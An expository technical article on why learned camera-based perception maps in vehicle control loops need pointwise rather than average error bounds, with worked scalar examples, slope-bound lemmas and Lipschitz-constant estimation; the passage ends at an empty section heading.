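# Pointwise error bounds for learned perception maps in feedback control

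## A learned perception map inside a feedback loop

A learned perception map is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates a physical quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from a camera image or similar high-dimensional sensor data. In a self-driving car or a drone, the estimate goes to a controller, which sets the steering or the motors. The vehicle moves, and the camera takes its next image from a new place. A pointwise error bound limits how far the estimate can be from the truth at a given state of the vehicle, whereas the usual test-set score gives only an average over many states. Proofs that a vehicle will stay in its lane start from a limit on the sensor's error. Data sheets for conventional sensors usually list such a limit, but researchers have to establish one for a neural network by other means.

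Designers accept such a component because nothing simpler does the job. According to the Stanford thesis *Safe machine learning-based perception via closed-loop analysis*, machine learning will probably enter aircraft and cars first for tasks that traditional automation cannot manage alone. The thesis focuses on the visual perception that human operators now provide.

### State, input and feedback

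The state of a system is the set of numbers that, given the inputs to come, determines how the system will move. For a drone at a fixed height four numbers will do: a position and a velocity along the east–west axis, and the same pair north–south. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, use this model for both a drone and a car in simulation. Along one axis it reads

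position(k+1) = position(k) + 0.1 velocity(k)

velocity(k+1) = velocity(k) + u(k)

where k counts time steps (a tenth of a second each, say) and u is the input, the push from the motors. A gust of wind adds a push that nobody commanded, which engineers call a disturbance and write w. Stacking positions and velocities into one vector x gives the general linear model:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + H w(k)

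The matrix A describes how the state evolves without input or disturbance, while B and H describe how the input and the disturbance affect it. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, assume all three matrices are known. That is a fair assumption for a vehicle, whose motion follows from mechanics, though the modeled vehicle is much simplified and, unlike a real car, can slide sideways on command.

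An introductory chapter on feedback from Caltech calls a system closed loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open loop when that cycle is broken. It describes stability as "bounded disturbances give bounded errors", so the drone is unstable in open loop. A single gust leaves it with a small sideways velocity, and without correction it keeps drifting. A broomstick balanced on a palm is worse, because its lean grows at a rate proportional to the lean itself. Feedback stabilizes both by measuring the deviation and pushing against it.

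A lecture course at the University of Illinois presents feedback control as a way to make unreliable or unstable components behave reliably. This works for weak motors and gusts because their effects show up in the measurements, but it doesn't work for errors in the measurements themselves. If the perception map places a car 30 cm to the left of its true position, even a faultless controller will steer the car until it sits 30 cm too far to the right, while the measurements show it in the middle of the lane.

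### The camera as a sensor with an error

Write z(k) for the image at step k. Dean and colleagues model it as

z(k) = q(x(k))

where q is the observation map, the function from the vehicle's state to what the camera records. They call q the generative model, a name that has nothing to do with image generators. Nobody knows q in closed form. Dean and Recht's simulated camera produces colour images of 300 by 400 pixels, so q turns four numbers into 360,000, and an exact formula for it would have to contain every building and kerb in view.

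The perception map p runs in the other direction. Engineers collect images together with the positions at which the camera took them, and fit p by supervised learning, so that it predicts the position from the image. Its output then plays the part of an ordinary sensor reading with an error e:

p(z(k)) = C x(k) + e(k)

The matrix C selects the part of the state that p estimates. For the drone, it keeps the two positions and drops the two velocities. Since the observation is q(x), the perception error is a function of the state, e(x) = p(q(x)) − C x.

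That last expression means that the perception error in this model is the same every time the vehicle returns to the same state. Averaging a hundred readings from the same spot therefore does not reduce it, although it would remove most of the noise in a textbook sensor, which is random from one reading to the next. Dean and colleagues conclude that the errors will not follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the standard controller for Gaussian noise is therefore no longer guaranteed to be optimal. In *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025) use the same measurement model for a camera-guided robot. They add that the error varies with the distance from the training data and can be biased and heavy-tailed.

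Writing z = q(x) also assumes that the state alone determines the image, which is not true outdoors. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the perception module a second argument for light, fog and rain, and leave it to experts in the application to decide which factors matter. In one of their simulated bad-weather scenes, the detector fails to detect the vehicle ahead. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) also includes an environment parameter in the observation map. Dean and colleagues keep q deterministic and note that many of their results extend to image noise if the perception map's response to it is bounded. Random pixel noise may meet this condition, but thick fog probably doesn't. A bound established for one kind of weather also does not by itself hold for another.

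### What one image leaves out

A single sharp photograph can reveal where the camera stood and which way it pointed. It does not reveal how fast the camera was moving. Dean and Recht build this into the model by writing z = g(C x), so that only part of the state shapes the image at all. They also assume that each camera pose produces a unique image, which they consider reasonable where the surroundings have enough distinct features. A long blank tunnel breaks the assumption. If two positions ten metres apart produce the same image, p must return the same answer for both, and at one of them it will be wrong by at least five metres however much data went into training. (Their simulated car blurs the division a little. They take its heading from the direction of its velocity, so the image depends on the velocities as well as the positions.)

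The missing velocity comes from the sequence of images. The simplest method subtracts successive position estimates and divides by the time between them. If the perception error never exceeds 10 cm, the difference between two estimates can be wrong by up to 20 cm. For images taken a tenth of a second apart, the velocity can therefore be wrong by up to 2 metres per second.

An observer does better by combining the images with the known dynamics. The classic form, due to Luenberger, keeps a running estimate x̂ of the whole state and updates it at each step. With y(k) = p(z(k)) for the perception map's output,

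x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L (y(k) − C x̂(k))

The first two terms predict the next state from the model. The bracket is the difference between the position obtained from the camera and the position the observer predicted, and the matrix L converts that difference into a correction of both position and velocity. If the measured position is repeatedly further east than predicted, the observer raises its estimate of the eastward velocity. Without disturbances or perception errors, the estimation error is multiplied by A − L C at each step, so it decays to zero when all the eigenvalues of that matrix have magnitude below one. An engineer can choose L to achieve this whenever the pair (A, C) is observable, meaning that a sequence of outputs determines the full state.

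For one axis of the drone, gains of 1 for position and 2.5 for velocity put both eigenvalues at 0.5. With the same 10 cm limit on the perception error, the velocity error is then at most half a metre per second once the effect of the initial guess has faded, which is a quarter of the bound for plain subtraction. However, the estimator corrects a wrong initial guess more slowly. A constant offset in the perceived position does not bias the velocity estimate, but it shifts the position estimate by the full offset, whatever the choice of L.

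C can be learned instead of fixed as a list of positions. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compresses each image to a handful of numbers and learns C along with the compression. The training objective rewards a C that allows the full state to be recovered from several successive outputs. The method also lets each image reach the controller one step late, to allow for processing time.

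### Measuring by the worst case

The maximum norm is the natural way to measure error when the limit is hard. For a vector, it is the largest absolute value among the entries, and for a signal, it is the largest such value over all time steps. Suppose a car has half a metre to spare on each side of its lane, and is 10 cm off centre for 99 time steps and 2 metres off for one. The maximum norm of its deviation is 2 metres, so it shows that the car left the lane. The root-mean-square deviation is only about 22 cm, which is within the half-metre margin even though the car left the lane.

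Dean and colleagues combine several limits into one number. They divide each deviation by its permitted size and each input by the actuator's maximum, then take the largest of these ratios over all time. If a car may deviate by at most half a metre and steer by at most ten degrees, a largest deviation of 30 cm gives 0.6 and a largest steering angle of nine degrees gives 0.9, so the overall figure is 0.9. Any figure below 1 means that the car stays within both limits. Dean and colleagues contrast this with the more common practice of minimising an expected sum of squares, which suits natural noise and aggregate behaviour but permits rare large excursions. The drawback of the worst-case approach is that it makes the controller cautious, because it has to allow for sequences of errors that may never occur.

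### Average, pointwise and uniform error

Statements about the perception error come in three strengths. The weakest concerns the average error, the mean size of e(x) over some distribution of states, which is what a test set estimates. A pointwise bound is stronger because it limits the error at a given state or image, and the limit may differ from one point to the next. A uniform bound is the strongest, a single number that the error does not exceed anywhere in a region.

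On a kilometre of road, the perception error might be 5 cm everywhere except along one metre, where a shadow raises it to 3 metres. The average error, with every position counted equally, is 5.3 cm. A pointwise bound of 5 cm at the 200-metre mark holds if the shadow lies elsewhere. A uniform bound for the whole road must be at least 3 metres.

When the training data are random, each bound holds only with a certain probability, which makes the difference between pointwise and uniform bounds subtler. Dean and Recht prove a pointwise bound for an image fixed in advance and caution that it applies directly to only a finite number of points. If such a bound holds with probability 99% at each of a hundred chosen positions, the chances of failure can add up to 100%, so there may be no guarantee that all hundred bounds hold at once. A vehicle passes through a continuum of positions, and its path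 depends on the errors made so far. Dean (2021) argues more broadly, in *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, that guarantees developed for static datasets do not always hold under feedback.

### Separating perception from control

The main alternative to this arrangement is an end-to-end policy, a single network that maps pixels directly to steering or motor commands. The network learns by imitating a skilled driver or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that these methods scale to demanding visual tasks, but object that the resulting policies are difficult to certify. A proof about an end-to-end policy has to cover the network, the camera and the vehicle together. With a separate perception map, everything unknown is in one term, e, which consists of a few numbers. The rest of the loop can be analyzed with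 linear control theory, which has decades of results on sensors with bounded errors.

Miao and colleagues give another reason, the certainty equivalence principle. Under suitable assumptions, an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately without losing performance. But Dean and colleagues point out that the best controller for the worst-case problem does not split this way, so their control law acts on the history of perception outputs without forming a state estimate. Leeman and colleagues drop the split because it also rules out useful behaviour, such as a robot taking a detour through places where its camera gives better information. They have run their controller on a small ground robot with images from its own camera. Both groups still keep the learned perception map as a separate component with its own error bound, which their proofs need.

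Separating perception from control limits the controller to the few numbers that the perception map outputs. If the state does not include pedestrians, for example, the controller cannot respond to one.

### A scalar system for worked numbers

The smallest system that shows the difficulties has one state and one input:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k)

Think of x as the offset from the middle of a lane. Without any input the offset grows by 20% per step and roughly doubles every four steps, so the system is open-loop unstable. The camera image is z = q(x), C is simply 1, and the controller is

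u(k) = −K p(z(k))

with a fixed number K, the gain. This is a certainty-equivalent controller: it uses the perception map's output as if the output were exact.

Suppose for the moment that it is exact, so that p(z) = x. Then

x(k+1) = (1.2 − K) x(k)

and after k steps the initial offset has been multiplied by (1.2 − K) to the power k. It shrinks to zero exactly when 1.2 − K lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means for K between 0.2 and 2.2. At K = 0.2 the offset stays where it was, and at K = 2.2 it changes sign at every step without shrinking. A gain of 1.2 removes it in a single step, 0.7 halves it each time, and 2 overshoots, taking an offset of 1 to −0.8 and then to 0.64. Disturbances stay under control as well. If a push of size at most 1 arrives at every step and K is 0.7, an offset that starts at zero never exceeds 2.

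With an imperfect perception map the same substitution gives

x(k+1) = (1.2 − K) x(k) − K e(x(k))

The perception error is multiplied by K when it enters the loop. K must exceed 0.2 to stabilise the system, so no stabilising gain can eliminate the error's effect.

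## Why a small average error does not certify the loop

With K = 1.2, the first term of that equation vanishes, and the next state depends only on the perception error. A vehicle also has to go places, so let the controller add a command v(k), the position it should take next:

u(k) = −1.2 p(z(k)) + v(k)

x(k+1) = v(k) − 1.2 e(x(k))

With exact perception, the state reaches each commanded position in one step, but a perception error at a single point can make the loop unstable.

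### A flaw at one point

Dean and Recht prove this with an example that applies directly to the scalar system. Suppose the perception map is exact for |x| < 1, except at x = 0.5, where it outputs 0. It also outputs 0 wherever |x| ≥ 1, because nobody collected training images there. The system starts at 0 and receives the commands 0.5, 0.4, and then 0 at every later step.

| Step | Position | Perception output | Command | Position if perception were exact |
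|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1 the input should cancel 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Because the perception output is 0, the input cancels none of it, and the 0.6 adds to the command of 0.4. This brings the offset to 1.0, where perception fails altogether. From there the offset grows by 20% per step and passes 6 at step 12. The perception output stays at 0 throughout, as it would for a vehicle in the middle of its lane.

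A more elaborate linear controller would not help. Dean and Recht allow any controller that adds up past perception outputs and past commands with fixed weights, and any growth factor a larger than 1 in magnitude. Every perception output in the example is 0, and no choice of weights turns a row of zeros into a correction. (The growth formula printed in the paper does not quite match its own sequence of commands. Those commands take the state to the edge of the interval, r, at step 2, and from then on it equals a^(k−2) r if the controller uses only the current command. The state diverges under either formula.)

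A plain order to hold position has the same effect as these seemingly contrived commands, where 0.5 hits the flaw exactly and 0.4 is just enough to reach the edge. If v stays at 0.5, the system moves to 0.5, then to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and then to 1.82 and 2.68. If the flaw were at 0.3 and the order were to hold 0.3, the system would swing between 0.3 and 0.66 and never leave the interval. The damage therefore depends on where the flaw lies, which the average error does not show.

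### What a test set measures

An error at a single point contributes nothing to the average error under any test distribution with a density. A more realistic flaw has some width. Suppose the perception map is exact except in the band from 0.499 to 0.501, where it outputs 0, and the test positions are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The band holds 0.1% of the test distribution and the error inside it is about 0.5, so the mean absolute error is about 0.0005. The root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight but is still only about 0.016. With 1,000 test images, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the band and both measured errors are zero. The command to hold 0.5 still drives the system out of the interval from any point in the band.

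A second perception map may be wrong by as much as 0.4 anywhere between −1 and 1. If the commands never exceed 0.5 in size, then from any position in this interval the next position is at most 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.98 from the middle. That is still inside the interval, so the same bound applies at the following step, and the system never leaves. This map's average error can be 800 times that of the first, yet its loop is safe for every sequence of such commands because its error is uniformly bounded over the interval.

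Learning theory does offer guarantees for the average. A generalisation bound limits how far the average error on fresh data from the same distribution can exceed the average on the sample. It holds with high probability over the draw of the sample, and the margin shrinks as the sample grows. For a fixed map with errors between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

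for N independent test images and a failure probability δ. With 10,000 images and δ = 1%, the margin is 0.015, thirty times what the whole band adds to the average.

More data would reduce the margin, but even the exact average implies little about the error at individual points. By Markov's inequality, the share of the distribution where the error reaches t is at most the average divided by t. An average of 0.0005 therefore permits errors of 0.5 on 0.1% of the positions, as happens in the flawed band, and the inequality does not show where those positions are. Dean and colleagues add that most generalisation bounds contain constants that depend on the class of functions used for the fit and that nobody can measure in practice.

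### How the loop changes the distribution

Both inequalities refer to the distribution that produced the test data. In operation, the controller and its commands determine which positions the vehicle visits. If the density of positions in operation is everywhere at most c times the test density, the average error in operation is at most c times the test average. For a vehicle that spends all its time evenly across the flawed band, c is 1,000 and the bound rises from 0.0005 to 0.5, which is its actual error there. If the vehicle stays at one exact point, no finite c exists, so the test average gives no bound on its error.

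Designing a new controller is enough to cause such a shift. Dean and colleagues point out that data collected under one controller come from the states it visited, and that a second controller built from the data will visit others. In simulation, they recorded training images while a controller with access to the true state followed a reference path. They then designed controllers by two standard methods, one minimising an expected quadratic cost and the other minimising the worst-case deviation. Neither design took into account that the perception error depends on the state, and both controllers drove the system away from the training data until perception and control failed together. Designing for the worst case did not prevent this, presumably because the assumed limit on the error held only near the training data.

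In a feedback loop, unlike in a static collection of photographs, an error also affects the images that follow. A wrong estimate can move the vehicle further from the training data, where the error is likely to be larger. Dean and Recht observed this with their simulated drone. Its training flights traced circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres, and its perception map averaged the recorded positions of the training images most similar to the current one. The drone followed an ellipse with half-axes of 38 and 40 metres well. On one with half-axes of 32 and 40 metres, which runs partly outside the training flights, the errors grew until the drone left the region those flights covered. The drone did not recover, even though perception briefly returned.

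Their simulated car comes closer to the counterexample, because its reference path lay entirely within the well-sampled positions. But the training drives had covered few headings at each position. The static test could not expose this gap because Dean and Recht gave the car the heading of a counterclockwise lap at every test position, as in training. They describe the result as a best-case evaluation. In the loop, errors took the car off its path until it left the covered region and lost stability. The car tracked the same path with SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which keeps adding new images to its map as the car drives.

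### Estimating the largest error from a sample

Dean notes that a lane detector that works well on average may still misclassify one image and cause a crash. An engineer might therefore use the test data to estimate the maximum error instead of the average error. The usual way to estimate a statistic's uncertainty is the bootstrap. It draws N values with replacement from the N measured errors, computes the statistic, repeats this many times and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

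The bootstrap generally works well for an average. It fails for a maximum because no resample can contain an error larger than the largest one in the original sample. A resample includes that largest error with a probability of about 63%, however large N is, so most resamples have the same maximum, and their spread doesn't indicate how large errors outside the sample could be. If 1,000 test images all miss the flawed band, every resample has a maximum of zero, and the bootstrap estimates the largest error as zero with no uncertainty.

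Dean and colleagues name this failure of the bootstrap as an obstacle to checking worst-case bounds after training. But Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, showed that resampling gives valid confidence intervals for the endpoint of a distribution in some situations, at least in the limit of large samples. An earlier example by Bickel and Freedman had suggested otherwise. Drawing resamples much smaller than the dataset also repairs the bootstrap in several cases. These repairs still rely on the largest values in the sample, so they are of little use when the flaw does not show up in the sample.

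The remaining option is to test enough images to catch rare errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than one image in 100,000 produces a large error, a tester needs about 300,000 independent images with no such error. This test limits only how often large errors occur. Conditional value at risk, the average error over a chosen worst fraction of cases, also measures how large they are. Dean and colleagues say that guaranteeing "five 9s of reliability" (99.999%) with this measure takes billions of samples. The figure is plausible because only about one sample in 100,000 falls among the relevant worst cases, so collecting even 10,000 of those takes about a billion samples.

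At ten images a second, a perception map that fails on only one image in 100,000 (99.999% reliability) still fails once every 2.8 hours on average.

### Accuracy against robustness

A low average error can mislead even on a familiar route if the weather changes. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, analyse a linear filter with constant gain that estimates the full state from perception outputs. They model the system as linear, with independent Gaussian disturbances and Gaussian measurement noise. They measure accuracy by the filter's long-run mean squared error, and sensitivity by how fast that error rises with the variance of the measurement noise.

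One theorem concerns the least sensitive filter among all those whose mean squared error stays below a given limit. According to the theorem, this filter's sensitivity falls strictly as the limit rises. Of the filters obtained by varying the limit, the Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error and the highest sensitivity. At the other extreme is a filter that ignores the measurements, so changes in the noise cannot affect it.

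A very simple case shows why. Let the state be a fresh random number with variance 1 at every step, and let the perception output be the state plus noise of variance R. If the estimate is G times the output, the mean squared error is

(1 − G)² + G² R

and the sensitivity is G², the factor in front of R. For R = 0.1 the best gain is about 0.91, with an error of 0.09. Should rain raise R to 2.5, the error of this filter jumps to 2.07, more than twice that of an estimate that ignores the camera (G = 0), which is always 1. A gain of 0.5 gives 0.28 in clear weather and 0.88 in rain.

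Al Makdah and colleagues tested a simulated vehicle at the same two noise levels. The controller with the Kalman filter tracked the path better at 0.1, but a controller with a more robust filter did better at 2.5. They also compared six filters using perception errors from the driving simulator CARLA in clear and rainy weather. Although those errors are not Gaussian, the most accurate filter was again the most sensitive.

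The theorem is narrower than the paper's title because it varies only the filter gain, so it doesn't imply that a more accurate perception map is less robust. The main proof assumes a system that is stable without control. Al Makdah and colleagues extend it to unstable systems, but leave open the case of eigenvalues with magnitude exactly one. Their vehicle falls into this case, so the evidence for it is numerical. They also state that their sensitivity measure captures the average effect of a change in the noise, not the effect of a single worst-case perturbation. Their model doesn't cover an error that recurs whenever the vehicle returns to the same position.

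### When an average can be enough

Dean and Recht conclude from their example that a guarantee of robustness requires pointwise error bounds. The example proves that no average error, not even zero, guarantees stability for an unstable system under every sequence of commands. But it assumes a linear controller, no second sensor and a perception map that is useless outside the interval, and an average can be more useful under other conditions.

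A system with 0.8 in place of 1.2 in both the dynamics and the controller is stable by itself. The commands 0.5, 0.4 and 0 now lead to 0.5, 0.8 and 0. Even a perception map that always outputs 0 cannot make the offset diverge, because an uncorrected offset shrinks by 20% per step. In such a system, a rare error causes a temporary deviation, though it may still be too large for the lane. The average error is a fair guide to average performance if the test positions resemble those in operation.

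The risk also depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose the commands for the original system are random and uniform between −1 and 1, so that with exact perception the vehicle's positions would have the same distribution as the test set. The chance of landing in the flawed band is then 0.1% per step and at most 1% over ten steps, which may be acceptable for a brief manoeuvre with a person ready to brake. Over an hour at ten steps per second, about 36 commands fall in the band. Dean and Recht remark that two contemporary works on learning from complex observations do not address stability because they consider only finite horizons.

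If the requirement is a probability, such as fewer than one failed trip in a hundred, the most direct evidence comes from running the complete loop with its final controller. If 300 independent trips all end safely, with starting points and commands drawn as they will be in operation, the failure probability per trip is below 1% with 95% confidence. The test includes images from the states that this controller visits and the effects of errors that build up during a trip. However, the tester should record failures or the largest error of each trip, because a single error of 0.5 in a trip of 1,000 steps again averages 0.0005. The guarantee no longer holds if someone changes the controller, the route or the length of the trip. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses calibration data, can extend such guarantees to error bounds over whole trajectories.

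A simple check would also have caught the bad reading in the example. The model predicts a position of 0.5 at step 1, so a rule that discards any reading more than 0.2 from the prediction would reject the reading of 0 and keep the system on course. Such a rule is nonlinear, so it falls outside the class of controllers that Dean and Recht consider, and it could miss an error that builds up gradually along the route.

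The example also needs a perception error that jumps by 0.5 over an arbitrarily short distance. If the error could change by no more than the distance travelled, a large error at one point would mean sizeable errors nearby, which would raise the average. An average of 0.0005 over the interval would then limit the error to about 0.045 at every point.

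## How smoothness extends a bound from training points to their surroundings

Suppose an engineer places the vehicle at every multiple of 0.1 between −1 and 1 and finds no perception error at any of these 21 positions. The true error function could still be

e(x) = M sin²(10πx)

which is zero at all 21 positions and equals M halfway between them. M could be 0.01 or 50, and the measurements would be the same. Assuming that the error varies without jumps or kinks does not help, because this function has derivatives of every order. A finer grid does not help either, since a faster oscillation would pass through zero at all of its points too.

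The measurements constrain the error between the measured positions once there is a limit on how fast the error can change with position. The steepest slope of this function is 10πM, or about 31M, so a slope limit of 0.4 keeps M below 0.013. For any function with the same slope limit and the same 21 zeros, the error halfway between neighboring positions is at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The 21 measurements cannot establish the slope limit. It depends partly on the perception map, which the engineer can inspect, and partly on the unknown observation map q.

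### The slope bound and Lemma 3.1

Dean and colleagues limit the change in the error as measured from a training point x_d. They call the error function S-slope bounded with radius r around x_d if

‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S ‖x − x_d‖

for every state x within distance r of x_d. A Lipschitz constant L satisfies the same inequality for every pair of states in that ball, so it is also a valid slope bound, but the converse fails. Suppose the error is 0.02 at x_d = 0, stays at 0.02 up to x = 0.1 and jumps to 0.05 there. Measured from x_d, the slope never exceeds 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. Two points on either side of the jump can be as close together as one likes, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

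Their Lemma 3.1, titled "Closeness implies generalization", states that under the slope bound

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(x_d)‖ + S ‖x − x_d‖

for every x within distance r of x_d. To prove it, write e(x) as e(x_d) plus the difference e(x) − e(x_d). By the triangle inequality, the size of the sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the size of the difference is at most S ‖x − x_d‖ by assumption.

The bound holds only if S is large enough. In the perception map with the flawed band around 0.5, the error is zero at a training point at 0.4 and about 0.5 in the band, so the slope between them is about 5. An engineer who assumes S = 0.4 would calculate a bound of 0.04 at 0.5, less than a tenth of the actual error, and nothing in the training data would show that the bound is wrong.

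### The certified region

Once S is known, the engineer can choose a permitted error γ and collect all the states where the lemma keeps the error below it. This certified region consists of every x that lies within r of some training point x_d and satisfies

‖e(x_d)‖ + S ‖x − x_d‖ ≤ γ

Dean and colleagues use the term "safe set" for the states where the perception error is guaranteed to be at most γ. The term refers only to the reliability of perception, and the set may well include states where the system would hit an obstacle. It is a union of balls around the training points x_d, each with radius (γ − ‖e(x_d)‖)/S, or r if that is smaller. For a training error of 0.02, S = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the radius is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2. In the scalar system, the balls around five such training points, at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, cover the whole interval from −1 to 1.

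A training point with an error of 0.06 certifies a radius of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and one with an error above 0.1 cannot certify any point, including itself. Fitting the training data perfectly would increase the radius from 0.2 to 0.25, while halving S would double it to 0.4. Making the error function flatter therefore extends coverage more than eliminating the remaining training error.

The distance has to include every variable that affects the error. For the simulated car that lost its path where positions were well sampled, those variables include heading. A distance that combines metres and radians also needs a scale between them, and the value of S depends on that scale.

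Using one value of S for the whole region can make the radius needlessly small at many training points. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant elsewhere. It proposes an average slope instead, but that leads to guarantees about average error, which do not help with pointwise bounds. The lemma does, however, also work with a separate S for each training point. If S is 0.1 around most of them and 0.4 near one building, the radius is 0.8 at most points (if the slope bound holds that far out) and 0.2 near the building.

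### Estimating the slope from a second dataset

To estimate S, Dean and colleagues collect additional data around each training point: N further images from states spread densely through the ball of radius r, again with known positions. For each of these states x_i they compute the slope

‖e(x_i) − e(x_d)‖ / ‖x_i − x_d‖

and take the largest value as the estimate Ŝ. The largest of N observed slopes cannot exceed the largest slope over the whole ball, and it is usually smaller because the steepest direction and distance fall between samples. Used directly in the lemma, Ŝ would make the certified region too large.

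Their Proposition 3.2 adds a margin under three conditions. The samples leave no gaps, so every state in the ball lies within ε of one of them. The error function has Lipschitz constant L in the ball. And the largest slope S occurs at some state x* at least a distance τ from the training point. Then

S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ

The proof compares x* with the nearest sample x′. The error changes by at most Ŝ ‖x′ − x_d‖ between x_d and x′, and by at most Lε between x′ and x*. Since x′ is at most ε further from x_d than x* is, the total change is at most

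Ŝ (‖x* − x_d‖ + ε) + L ε

Dividing by ‖x* − x_d‖, which is at least τ, gives the result. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign before L where there should be a plus, but the proposition itself is correct.)

For an observed slope of 0.3, a spacing of 0.01, τ = 0.1 and L = 0.7, the corrected value is 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.40. The radius of 0.2 above uses this value as S. The uncorrected 0.3 would have given a radius of 0.27, so the correction shrinks the radius by about a quarter.

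The engineer measures Ŝ and chooses ε, but has to assume L and τ. If L is really 1.4, S can be as large as 0.47 and the safe radius falls to 0.17. If the steepest slope occurs only 0.02 from the training point, S can be as large as 0.80 and the radius falls to 0.1. If the error rises quickly beside the training point and then levels off, the slope keeps increasing towards x_d, so no positive τ exists and the proposition does not apply. A network that has memorised its training images could have an error like this.

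An engineer who trusts L can use 0.7 itself as the slope bound, since any Lipschitz constant is valid, and get a radius of 0.11 without a second dataset. With the second dataset, every state in the ball is within 0.01 of a state where the error was measured, so its error is at most the largest measured error plus 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. In the example, no measured error within 0.2 of the training point can exceed 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the bound is 0.087, lower than the lemma's 0.1. The slope form is still useful because the closed-loop proof needs a bound that grows in proportion to the distance from the training data.

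Covering a ball of radius r at spacing ε takes (r/ε)^d samples on a regular grid, where d is the number of coordinates. For r = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, each training point needs 20 samples in one dimension, 400 in two and 8,000 in three. Certifying a cube from −1 to 1 in three dimensions takes 125 training points with a radius of 0.2, or a million samples. Collecting them at ten images a second would take 28 hours. Each sample needs an accurate position from another sensor, because a label that is wrong by 0.01 at a distance of 0.01 changes the observed slope by 1.

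### Why data alone cannot supply a Lipschitz constant

For safety, an engineer needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, which is hard to estimate from data. Dean and colleagues note that estimating L requires further smoothness assumptions, so a limit on the slope would rest on, for example, a limit on the curvature. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that L is a supremum over the whole space, so nobody can estimate an upper bound on it without sampling every point. The paper does prove that a lower confidence bound converges to the true constant as the data grow.

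Convergence can also be slow. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case for n uniformly random samples in d dimensions. The probability that the largest slope between any two samples misses the true constant by more than a tolerance δ is at most

3 exp(−n κ δ^(2d−1))

where κ depends only on the dimension. To halve the tolerance at the same failure probability, n must double in one dimension, but in three dimensions it must grow by a factor of 32.

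### Upper and lower envelopes

Lemma 3.1 uses one training point at a time. If the slope bound holds around several of them, each one limits the error at x, and all the limits apply at once. For a single estimated coordinate, the error lies between a lower and an upper envelope:

largest of e(x_i) − S |x − x_i| ≤ e(x) ≤ smallest of e(x_i) + S |x − x_i|

Control engineers call this approach set-membership estimation, because it keeps the set of all functions that fit the data and the assumption. If S = 0.4 and two training points at 0 and 0.4 have errors of 0.02 and −0.02, the lemma bounds the error halfway between them by 0.10 in magnitude, while the envelopes bound it by 0.06. The largest error the envelopes allow anywhere between the two points is 0.08 in magnitude.

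If S is a Lipschitz constant, both envelopes pass through the data and have that same constant. Either could be the true error, so no method can obtain a tighter bound from the same assumption. If the lower envelope rises above the upper one anywhere, S is too small, but S may still be too small between the samples even if they never cross.

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* bounds the size of the error at a point by adding each training point's error to L times the distance to that training point, then taking the smallest sum. A second version takes the largest training error in the part of the state space that the vehicle may reach and adds L times the dispersion, the size of the largest gap in the data. For a simulated car, the estimated L is 0.024 and the dispersion is 0.69, so L times the dispersion is only about 0.017. The gap is large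 despite 250,000 training images because the data vary in eight coordinates: two for position, one for heading and five for the obstacles. A regular grid with that many points would have fewer than five per coordinate.

For a robot arm that estimates the orientation of a rubber duck in its gripper, the estimated constant is 2.45, about a hundred times larger. A distance of 0.04 from the nearest training point then adds 0.1 to the bound, as much as the final orientation error the task permits. The two constants measure different quantities in different units, but L for one task can't be inferred from its value for another.

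### Extrapolating from the largest observed slopes

Both constants are estimated using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for the error of a learned model of a robot's motion, and the same procedure applies to perception without changes.

They draw many random pairs of states, compute the slope of the error between the two states in each pair, and keep the largest slope. Repeating this gives a collection of maxima. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of a suitably rescaled maximum settles down as the number of pairs grows, it approaches one of three families. Only one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end:

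P(maximum ≤ w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w below γ

Here γ is that upper end, not the permitted error used above, and α and β set the scale and shape. If the maxima follow this distribution, γ is the Lipschitz constant. Knuth and colleagues fit the three parameters, test the fit and add a safety margin of several standard errors. If the fitted γ were 0.36 with a standard error of 0.02, the estimate at 97.5% confidence would be 0.36 + 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.40.

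In a small example from Knuth and colleagues, a constant of 0.19, a gap of 0.36 and a largest training error of 0.116 give a uniform bound of about 0.186.

The method assumes that the maxima follow the type of distribution it fits, which seems a milder assumption than a known L. But the stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. The goodness-of-fit test can reject a clearly wrong fit but cannot prove that a fit is correct. As with the bootstrap, the result cannot account for a flaw that the sample missed.

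### Certified constants of the network

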